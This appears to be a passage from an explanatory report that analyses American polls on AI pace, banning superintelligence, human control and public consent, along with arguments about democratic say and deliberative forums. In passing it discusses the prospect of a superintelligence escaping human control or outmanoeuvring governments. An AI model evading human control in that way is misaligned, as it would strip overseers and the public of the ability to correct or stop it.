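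None of the polls described here used either kind of scale, so they can't show how many people feel anxious about AGI. A pollster could learn a good deal by asking a representative sample how many days in the past two weeks they had worried about AI, what worried them, and whether the worry had affected their sleep or work.

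## Whether people want superintelligence built

Polls on the pace of AI, on banning superintelligence and on human control measure different opinions, although headline writers often count them all as opposition to AI. Someone may think AI is moving too fast but still want companies to build superintelligence eventually, or want superintelligence banned without caring how quickly chatbots improve. Americans agree most about control, with about eight in ten wanting humans to keep it. Around two-thirds think AI is moving too fast. Whether a majority supports a ban depends on what other options the pollster offers.

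### The pace of AI

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled a probability sample of 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most of the rest thought the pace was about right.

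Polls from earlier in the year gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% in March, and the two May polls by YouGov (2026) described earlier found 71% and 65%. In all four polls, only 1% or 2% thought AI was moving too slowly.

The results differ partly because some respondents had no opinion. In the Pew and Blue Rose polls, about 15% said they weren't sure. Excluding them, 75% of Pew's respondents and 67% of Blue Rose's thought AI was moving too fast. The three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, so hardly anyone was undecided.

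AP-NORC interviewed people a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Jacob Coxon resigned, yet its figure is no higher than most figures from the spring. Comparing results from different pollsters can't reveal a change of a few points, but a large rise in alarm about the pace of AI would probably have shown up.

People may also mean different things by "too fast". TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 51% of respondents in the May YouGov poll said AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Others may mean that it is moving faster than the law, or faster than they can learn to use it. In the Blue Rose survey, 41% were pessimistic about the future development of AI, so at least 16% of respondents thought it was moving too fast without being pessimistic about it.

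Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's late-May poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In the AP-NORC poll in September, 76% and 54% did. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the September poll, notes that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Some Republicans may have followed his lead, though differences between the two polls could also explain some of the change.

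### Slowing AI and stopping it

CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Similarly, in a Quinnipiac poll that month, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Some pollsters have asked people to choose between care and speed in AI development. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). That question made speed unattractive by tying it to a risk of mistakes. A Fox News poll gave a better reason for speed, staying ahead of countries like China, but about eight in ten voters still chose the careful approach (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

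Neither question had an option for people who were happy with the current pace. About a quarter of AP-NORC's respondents were happy with it, and most people like them would presumably choose "careful" over "rushed". So 77% is too high an estimate of how many people want AI to slow down.

People also seem willing to accept slower progress for safety, even if they don't mind the pace itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When Rutgers University asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% minimal. Strict regulation is a stronger demand than independent safety standards, and the Rutgers question gave a reason to favour minimal regulation.

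### From "until proven safe" to "never"

Most surveys on superintelligence come from organisations that want governments to regulate it. For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, its term for superintelligence. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop it, at least until it is proved safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

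That 64% combines two different opinions. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that ran the survey, reports that 30% of respondents chose "never". The other 34% or so would accept superintelligence on a condition, and some of them may be looking forward to it. People objected less to "expert-level AI", which resembles AGI, with 17% saying never and 40% wanting to wait for proof of safety.

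Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It covered scientific discoveries beyond human researchers and plans that could outmanoeuvre human organisations, as well as the enormous benefits supporters expected and the extreme risks critics expected. Some explanation was necessary because many people wouldn't otherwise have known what they were judging. But the answers therefore reflect opinion after a short briefing, which may differ from what people thought before reading it.

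Respondents took both sides of the briefing seriously. Sixty-seven percent said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said potential human extinction was a good reason not to. Oddly, 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop it. Some of them probably didn't believe in the danger, and others may have been confused by a question about bad reasons for not doing something.

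Three newer surveys covered similar policies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives results from 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) from 1,007 in June. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September. The table shows how much the answers depend on the question.

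| Source | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Whether AI development is "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Balara | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI | 73% support |
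| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI, with options from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 30% never, about 34% only once safe and controllable, 5% as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and controllable, "with strong public support" | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
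| AI Policy Institute | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they show they "can control them" | 82% agree, 8% disagree, 10% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban "for the time being" on AI "more powerful than those currently in existence", or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 19% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory "safety measures and security standards" | 21% ban, 66% standards, 13% not sure |
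| Mousicos | Companies building AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

The AI Policy Institute's three questions are the most revealing because the same voters answered them all. In the first, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. The last two described a similar policy, a ban that would end once research had shown that more powerful systems were safe, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. So at least 61% of the voters agreed with the first policy but did not choose the ban.

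Some of them may have just agreed with a reasonable-sounding statement, as people tend to do in surveys. The ban also went further than the statement. It covered any system more powerful than today's, including ones that would still be worse than people at most things. And the mandatory standards included measures to stop AI from evading human control. A voter could think these measures would make a ban unnecessary, but an AI researcher who doubts that anyone knows how to control a superintelligence would not. Voters choosing between the two policies were therefore implicitly taking a position on whether such measures would work, which experts haven't settled.

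Support for the ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets this as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. The pattern was similar for data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban it, compared with 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and worker protections.

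People's answers can also conflict when they rate policies one at a time. In the 2025 survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both, although companies can't do both at once. Those respondents probably meant they would welcome almost anything more cautious than what companies are doing now.

The word "until" also leaves room for disagreement about how long a prohibition would last. Someone who expects researchers to prove superintelligence safe by 2030 and someone who thinks they never will can both agree to wait. The Future of Life Institute's February statement required a broad scientific consensus, which could take decades given how far apart experts are now. It also required strong public support, so people who thought scientists alone should decide had no way to say so. That may be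 one reason 24% weren't sure about the statement, compared with 14% for a statement in the same survey that operators should be able to shut powerful systems down promptly.

The best available estimate is that about three in ten Americans say nobody should ever build superintelligence. A majority opposes building it now or without proof that it is safe. It would be wrong to add these groups together and report that most Americans want a permanent ban, or to conclude from the 21% that the rest are content for companies to go ahead.

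### Who commissioned the polls

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its 2025 report describes the results as a clear mandate for policymakers. The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but in its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network calls the findings "our polling" and uses them to argue for immediate legislation. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, ran the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey and conducted one of its own in 2026.

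A sponsor can influence a poll's results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, their order and the alternatives people see. The AI Policy Institute says it avoided questions designed to push people towards an answer, but one of its poll statements asserted "a serious risk of losing control" of AI before saying that Congress should address it. That wording made agreement likely, and 84% agreed. The Future of Life Institute's February survey asked voters to choose between two short paragraphs, one of which combined human control of AI with an off-switch and honesty about what AI can do. That paragraph won by 77% to 11%, but the mention of honesty may have added to its support, since few people would oppose that.

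The reporting can also be careless. Bryson Gillette's summary of the 2025 survey puts the share who accept developing expert-level AI under current conditions at just under one in ten, but a later page gives 17% without explaining the difference.

Pollsters with no obvious stake in the issue mostly find opinion leaning the same way. Pew, AP-NORC and YouGov all found that a majority thinks AI is moving too fast, and Quinnipiac found overwhelming support for safety standards. AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. That is close to the AI Policy Institute's 84%, though AP-NORC's question didn't include the claim about a serious risk. Respondents could rate every goal highly, and about as many gave protecting workers the same rating, so the result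 doesn't show how people would weigh control against other goals.

Neutral pollsters find more disagreement than the AI Policy Institute does on some points. The institute found that 55% of voters supported working with other countries on safety standards and 26% were opposed. When a Fox News poll in May 2026 asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on regulation and acting independently, they split 51% to 49%. The institute also calls partisan differences "negligible", and Democrats and Republicans in its survey were only 6 points apart on coordination. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

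The AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 to show that its methods were sound, and the results were similar. That is good evidence that the institute's respondents, who came from opt-in panels, were not unusual. But the comparison can't reveal bias in the wording, because YouGov used the same wording.

Sponsorship, however, can't explain why support for prohibition varies so much. The lowest figure in the table comes from the AI Policy Institute itself, and it is below the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to stop until their systems had been evaluated. The number and type of answer options matter more here than who paid for the poll. But nearly all the evidence about superintelligence comes from groups with a stake in the debate, since the neutral polls asked about AI in general or "powerful AI systems". A pollster such as Pew could help by asking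 a probability sample the 2025 question, offering "never", "only once proven safe" and faster options.

### Whether people feel they have a say

Critics of AI companies often say that nobody asked the public whether it wanted AGI. It is hard to tell from polls how many people agree, because the closest questions are about something slightly different.

A majority of Americans told Pew Research Center (2025) that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. That could mean being able to switch off an unwanted chatbot, refuse to let software screen a job application or keep a child's photographs out of a training set. None of these would give a person a say in whether a company builds superintelligence, and someone with little interest in them may still feel strongly that voters should decide about AGI.

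A better question appears in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| They do not | 37% | 47% |
| I don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |

Hardly anyone feels that AI's leaders represent their interests, but in March 2026 almost as many people said they didn't know enough as said they weren't represented. The totals suggest that over the year some people who had been unsure decided that AI's leaders weren't on their side. This is only indirect evidence about having a say, because people can feel well represented by an official they never voted for, or feel ignored by a decision they were consulted on at length.

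The Future of Life Institute's February survey came closer to asking about participation. Given two paragraphs to choose from, 69% preferred the one in favor of the public guiding big decisions about AI's role in society, rather than leaving them only to executives or officials. But that paragraph was also against monopolies and in favor of sharing AI's benefits widely, so voters could have chosen it for those reasons without wanting to be consulted.

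Respondents to the 2025 survey most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI. The technology companies building it came fourth overall, but first among people who scored low on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do.

Many people may want someone they trust to make the decision rather than take part themselves, but they may not trust their elected representatives to make it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. A survey could usefully ask a random sample how much influence people like them have over whether companies build AGI and, separately, how much they ought to have. The gap between the answers would measure how much people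 feel left out of the decision. Whether a favourable answer in a poll could count as consent is a separate question.

### Opposing it and expecting it anyway

Many people who don't want superintelligence think someone will build it. In the 2025 survey, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and 23% expected government action or a lack of technical progress to prevent it. Because 64% said that nobody should develop it without proof of safety, if at all, at least 31% of adults both held that view and expected superhuman AI to arrive. Some of them probably thought that developers would prove it safe first. But the most common expectation was that companies would develop it with minimal safeguards.

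These Americans were much more confident that superintelligence was coming than the Swedes surveyed in 2024, two-thirds of whom said there would never be superintelligent machines beyond human control. But the Swedish question covered only machines beyond human control, which is a narrower possibility than superintelligence in general. The American respondents had also just been told that several companies intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

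Among people who did well on the survey's test of what AI can already do, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of those who did badly. But only 59% of people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert expected it, compared with 70% of those who claimed only a basic understanding. People's confidence in their knowledge of AI evidently doesn't always match how much they know, as the Rutgers survey also found.

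In Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey, 61% of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if companies built it, and 58% opposed building it. So at least a few voters must have expected humans to lose control without saying they were opposed. They might have been undecided, or thought an AI in charge would do a better job than people.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks replacing him on the highway. He also brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding that AI was going to evolve. His remark expresses resignation, which goes beyond expecting AI to advance. Someone who is resigned to AGI thinks that opposing it is pointless and has given up on influencing it.

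None of the figures above measures how common that is. A pollster could find out by asking whether it would make any difference if most of the country opposed building superintelligence. The answer could also help explain why people prefer standards to a ban. Someone who would rather nobody built superintelligence, but thinks companies will build it whatever the law says, has a reason to choose standards because they seem more achievable. Researchers could test this by telling half of a sample that many countries have banned human cloning, then offering everyone the AI Policy Institute's choice between standards and a ban. If the ban were more popular among those told about cloning, some of the support for standards would come from a belief that a ban can't work.

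### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Before the congressional elections of November 2026, several groups suggested that AI could influence how people voted. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. A few days before the vote, Mousicos wrote that fears about AI could affect the result.

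Polls like these probably overstate how much AI influenced votes. A question about a candidate's position on AI mentions only that issue, while a ballot also shows the candidate's party. A voter who favors regulating AI may still choose a candidate who opposes regulation but shares the voter's views on taxes and abortion. People can also expect AI to matter more in future while thinking it doesn't matter much yet.

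For AI to help one party nationally, a good number of voters would have had to care about it and to favour the same side. Neither seems likely. Around 5% of voters had named AI as one of their top two issues that summer. If they divided between the parties as adults in the AP-NORC poll did, with 23% trusting the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, the advantage to the Democrats would have been:

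0.05 × (0.23 − 0.21) = 0.001

That is a tenth of a percentage point of the electorate, enough to matter only in an extremely close race. The calculation is rough, because people who care most about AI may not divide like everyone else. AI was also more prominent in the news by November, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of it, but many of them would have voted against his party anyway. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% of likely voters already disapproved of how he was doing his job.

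AI could have mattered more in particular places. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in major races by October and that local opposition to them had grown during the year. Exposure to AI at work may matter too. The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's poll, reported that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

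All of these polls predate the election, so they can't show whether AI changed any result. Researchers could survey people who had just voted about which issues influenced their choice, and check whether candidates who opposed data centres did better than their party usually does in the same districts.

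## The argument that building AGI needs public consent

Many critics of AI companies object that nobody asked them whether they wanted AGI. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* quotes Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, who complains that "basically six people" are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Harris says the heads of the leading AI companies see a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and are willing to take that risk without asking the public.

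Written out as an argument, the complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a right to a say in any activity that would expose them to a grave risk they can't avoid.
2. Building AGI would expose almost everyone to such a risk.
3. Nobody has given people a say in whether companies build it.
4. So companies that build AGI now are wronging people.

### Testing the premises

"A say" in the first premise could mean a veto, like the one a patient has over surgery, or a fair part in a joint decision. Giving everyone a veto can't work, because one person could block AGI and another could block the decision not to build it. Someone with a disease that AGI might cure, for example, is also affected if nobody builds it. The premise is plausible only if "a say" means a right to take part in a decision that may go against you. Sigal Samuel, who defends public consent in an essay for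 Vox, quotes a Roman proverb that fits this reading: "What touches all should be decided by all."

The size of the risk is less decisive than it seems. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million of the world's eight billion people each year, a risk of 0.015% a year and about 1% over 70 years. For one person, a lifetime of traffic is roughly as deadly as a single 1% chance of human extinction, yet few people think carmakers needed the world's permission. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk from AI five to ten times higher than that. More importantly, governments can respond to road deaths with speed limits and safer cars, while extinction would leave nobody to change the rules. The first premise is most convincing for harms that people can't undo.

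Knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Estlund's point to a superintelligence that governs people, but it also applies to the people who would build one. A company would commit the same fallacy if it argued that it doesn't need the public's consent because it understands AI better than the public does.

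Rost also describes a theory under which authority doesn't need consent. For example, a trustee can manage a child's money without the child's permission, as long as she acts in the child's interest and someone can remove her. AI companies would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the public can't dismiss their leaders and people might be unable to switch off a superintelligence.

Experts disagree about the second premise. Yann LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe at effectively zero, and if he is right, the premise has to rest on some other harm. Defenders of the argument can appeal to what the builders believe. According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that the technology might kill everyone at 25%. A company led by someone who believes that can't excuse itself by citing LeCun. But this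 version of the argument doesn't apply to a builder who sincerely thinks AGI is safe. To include that builder, the premise would have to be that a risk counts when many qualified people take it seriously, as most of the researchers in the 2023 survey did.

The third premise is too sweeping if it means that companies have never consulted anyone. Truthdig claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots. It contrasts this with Sam Altman's 2016 statement to *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI's board is still a small group of mostly business leaders. But Meta has consulted random samples of people about its AI products through organised discussions. Citizens also elect governments that could restrict AI. The premise is true in the narrower sense that no public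 has decided whether companies should build AGI at all.

### A green light as well as guardrails

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, want the public to make that decision. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), they complain that the debate about regulating AI has covered only guardrails, meaning rules that limit the harm from technology that companies have already chosen to build. They argue that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. In a democracy, people are supposed to govern together as equals, so a few people at a few companies shouldn't decide for everyone whether to build it. Even a company board with a public-interest mission can't represent everyone AGI would affect.

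Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks for the public's views still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. When the public interest conflicts with profit, for example over which data to train on, they expect the company to choose profit because of the billions invested in it. If the public did approve AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public laboratory working alongside the private ones.

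Their most distinctive argument would apply even if AGI were perfectly safe in the usual sense. If it were obedient and better than most people at every cognitive task, it would also be better at governing. A town council might ask it to draft parking rules, then to enforce them, and eventually to decide which of the town's problems deserved attention. Each step could make the town run better, but in the end the residents would no longer be setting its priorities. An off-switch wouldn't help much, because research on automation suggests that people are poor at supervising systems that usually work.

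This gives the second premise some support that doesn't depend on extinction. But it is a prediction about how people will behave, and most people say they want humans to stay in control. They might change their minds after an AI had run the buses well for ten years. A single vote on whether to build AGI also couldn't prevent a gradual loss of human control through hundreds of small decisions. To prevent that, a country would need guardrails, in the form of lasting limits on what officials may hand over to machines. This part of Lazar and Pascal's case therefore supports guardrails at least as much as a vote.

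A public decision on whether to build AGI would also need a definition of it. Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a system that matches the median human at any cognitive function. A vote now would be too late under the loosest definition in use, by which AGI arrived years ago, and might be decades early under the strictest.

### Using AI and agreeing to AGI

Some people answer that the public has already consented by using AI. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. Samuel replies that consent has to be informed and free. She says many users know little about the technology's downsides or use it because they fear falling behind at work. She herself stays on X only because her profession treats it as important. In the Rutgers survey, almost a third of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI.

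Her better reply is that consent to one thing isn't consent to another. Someone who lets a chatbot write a shopping list has not agreed to a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Paying for a subscription doesn't authorise everything the company does with the money, even if subscriptions help pay for AGI research and the company is open about its goal. Users also can't consent for anyone else, just as a driver who accepts the dangers of driving can't accept them for the cyclist next to her.

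Samuel distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, such as the system that predicts protein shapes, which she welcomes. That distinction has become harder to make because chatbots are already fairly general and companies make them more capable with each release. Customers may therefore never see a separate product called AGI that they can refuse to buy.

### Cars and human cloning

Samuel argues that building AGI needs public consent even though nobody held a referendum on the printing press or electricity. Consulting the public would have been hard before mass communication, Samuel says, and those inventions didn't threaten to wipe out humanity.

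The car is a useful test of this argument because it endangers people who never chose to drive. Most countries let cars onto the roads without a vote and brought in driving tests, speed limits and seat-belt laws later. A rare exception was the Swiss canton of Graubünden, which banned cars in 1900. Its voters upheld the ban several times before they accepted cars in 1925. So it was possible to put a new technology to a vote even then, but Graubünden's voters could see what cars did elsewhere before deciding. Voters on AGI might not have that advantage, because if AGI went badly wrong, the harm might reach every country.

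If AGI is more like the car, societies can probably learn as they go, and the lack of a vote beforehand is not a serious problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology supports this comparison. Researchers who expect a rapid and irreversible loss of control think societies would learn too late. How reassuring the car's history is therefore depends on which experts are right.

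Lazar and Pascal, like Samuel, use human cloning to show that a technology isn't inevitable. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and there is still no confirmed case of it. This is good evidence that societies can refuse a technology in advance, but weaker evidence that they need a popular vote to do so, because legislatures passed most of the bans. Samuel also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, where mostly the scientists themselves decided what limits to accept.

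Cloning was also much easier to refuse than AGI. Unlike AGI, it offered little profit and no obvious military advantage. People knew roughly what a clone was, and scientists widely agreed that trying to make one would endanger the child, whereas there is no such agreement about what AGI is or how dangerous building it would be.

### Whether the public can judge, and whether governments already have

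Another objection is that people can't judge something they have never seen. Samuel mentions the remark, doubtfully attributed to Henry Ford, that his customers would have asked for faster horses. She accepts that most people don't understand the details of AI, but thinks they can still say which direction they want society to take and whether some kinds of AI should exist.

This suggests a division of labour in which experts estimate the risk and the public decides whether it is worth taking. That works well when a surgeon says an operation kills one patient in fifty, but badly when one expert says 0% and another says 99%, because a voter's answer will then depend mostly on whom she believes. Goldman's tests for choosing between experts rarely settle whom she should believe. But legislators are no better placed to decide this than other laypeople, and a company's leaders have money at stake.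 So the difficulty is a reason to doubt anyone's judgment about AGI, not a special reason to leave out the public.

A further objection is that elected governments already represent the public. A law that permitted AGI on certain conditions would give people a say in the ordinary democratic sense. Legislatures often delegate important decisions, for example to central banks, but Rost notes that they can monitor the institutions they empower and take the power back. AI companies mostly rely instead on the general freedom to do whatever the law doesn't forbid. That freedom is also part of democratic law, and it is a sensible rule for ordinary products such as toasters. The dispute is over whether a legislature's silence should also count as permission to risk an irreversible catastrophe.

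In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This makes it hard to argue that official inaction reflects what the public wants, though people are dissatisfied with their governments about many things, and that doesn't cancel a government's authority. Even an American law would represent only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

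### Rivals who would build it anyway

If one company or country stops to ask permission, another may build AGI first. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly, and Altman agreed within hours. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think agreement between company leaders isn't enough, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026).

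They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat for days. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets a small but certain meal, and the stag escapes. No hunter prefers the hare, but each may settle for it if he expects the others to leave. The table gives made-up values for one company's results.

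| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is the better choice when p is above two-thirds, so anything that makes the rival's promise more believable helps by raising p. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 would create one, because racing would then be worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than 4p.

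The 3 is lower than the 4 because racing alone might ruin everyone, including the winner. A leader who thinks AGI is safe would value winning alone much more, so the game could be a prisoner's dilemma for her. Experts who disagree about the danger of AGI are therefore also disagreeing about whether a voluntary slowdown could hold.

Landemore and Tang think the companies and governments developing AGI need a way to check on each other and a witness they all trust. Outside evaluators can do some of the checking, but they won't reassure a rival government if the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and national governments.

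The objection also doesn't show that asking the public is pointless. If China really would build AGI first, that is a good argument to put to voters. Some would find it convincing, and the public may decide to race. A company that uses its rivals as a reason not to ask makes that decision for the public, based on what O'Sullivan describes as a story of inevitability promoted by the people building the technology.

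### Informed consent when experts disagree

Before an operation, a surgeon should explain the procedure, its possible benefits and harms, and the alternatives, so that the patient can give informed consent. Nobody can give the public a comparable explanation of AGI that most experts would accept, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this.

One argument is that uncertainty about AGI's risks strengthens the duty to ask the public. Doctors need more explicit permission for an experimental drug than for a routine one. Volunteers in a drug trial can agree to unknown risks, as long as someone has told them the risks are unknown. If even the best-informed people can't agree on whether AGI would be a disaster, none of them has much of a claim to decide for everyone else.

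The opposite conclusion is that nobody can answer the question yet. Steven Boykey Sidley, who wrote the Daily Maverick column and wants a referendum, admits he has no idea what question to put on the ballot. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* records the same split among a group of volunteers. One said that "we don't have enough knowledge now to answer that", while another wanted preventive measures immediately, before AI becomes AGI or superintelligence.

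Each side is right about a different kind of disagreement. People can consent to a risk whose size is disputed. A voter who hears that half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and half at 90% can refuse, or accept because she thinks the possible benefits are worth it, so disagreement about the danger is a reason to ask the public. But if she pictures AGI as an office assistant, she hasn't consented to a system that could outmanoeuvre a government. Disagreement about what AGI means is therefore a reason to ask about something more specific, such as a system that can improve its own design without human help.

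Even if the question can't be answered yet, that doesn't mean companies may go ahead, just as a surgeon who can't explain an operation doesn't gain permission to perform it. Supporters of AGI can reply that doctors do treat unconscious patients in an emergency, and that people die of diseases AGI might cure during every year of delay. The two sides start from different defaults. In medicine, doctors need permission before they operate, while in business, people may sell whatever the law allows. The case for the medical default gets stronger the harder a mistake would be to undo, so it is much stronger for a system that might escape human control than for a slightly better chatbot.

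Governments could also ask for permission in stages. The public, or its representatives, might allow systems up to a certain level of ability, look at what happened, and then decide about the next level. Each decision would be easier than a single vote on AGI. This approach depends on nothing irreversible happening between stages, and experts also disagree about whether that would hold.

### Polls, votes, laws and deliberation

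People who say the public should decide about AGI can have quite different procedures in mind.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they have to go on | What the result can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample of the public | What they already know and the wording of the question | Provide evidence of opinion |
| Vote | Everyone who turns out | News and campaigning | Give or refuse permission, if the law makes it binding |
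| Representatives' decision | Elected officials | Advice from experts, civil servants and lobbyists | Give permission that later officials can withdraw |
| Deliberated judgment | A small, usually random sample | Briefings, discussion and questions to experts | Suggest what an informed public would think |

A poll can't provide consent because respondents don't know that they are authorising anything, some make up an answer on the spot, and support for a ban on more powerful AI can triple when the question offers a different alternative. A vote can provide consent, but a voter has little reason to spend weeks studying AGI when her ballot is one of millions. Deliberation gives a few people the time and a reason to learn, but everyone else has not taken part, so its conclusions need approval by a vote or a legislature to have authority.

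*DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polls. Organisers bring together randomly sampled citizens with differing views for structured discussions of policy, and measure their opinions before and after.

### What happened when people deliberated about AI

In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran a deliberative poll of 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discussed the proposals in small groups by video, where software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to join in. Each group then agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A control group answered the same surveys without taking part.

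| Participants' views | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has positive impacts on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| Oppose glasses that are always processing and decide for themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Oppose having no rules for AI glasses in public | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Support letting workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Support letting governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |

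Participants liked AI more afterward and also wanted more rules for the glasses. They did not become much more supportive of the government making those rules, and the change in their average rating of that proposal could easily be due to chance. The share with no opinion fell sharply. For glasses that automatically determine when to record, it fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, about half as much as opposition rose. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore be people forming an opinion for the first time.

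Opinions of AI also improved in the nine other national samples from Meta's forums in 2023 and 2024, by between 1 point in South Africa and almost 12 in Turkey. Those forums were about chatbots and AI agents. Participants may have learned something that reassured them, or they may have come to like AI more because they enjoyed a day of discussion organised by a company that sells it.

These forums are a clear example of what Lazar and Pascal mean by inputs. Meta could learn how people want its glasses to behave, but nobody asked them whether Meta should build superintelligence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab similarly describes a related industry-wide forum as a way for AI companies to benefit from "considered public perspectives in developing products".

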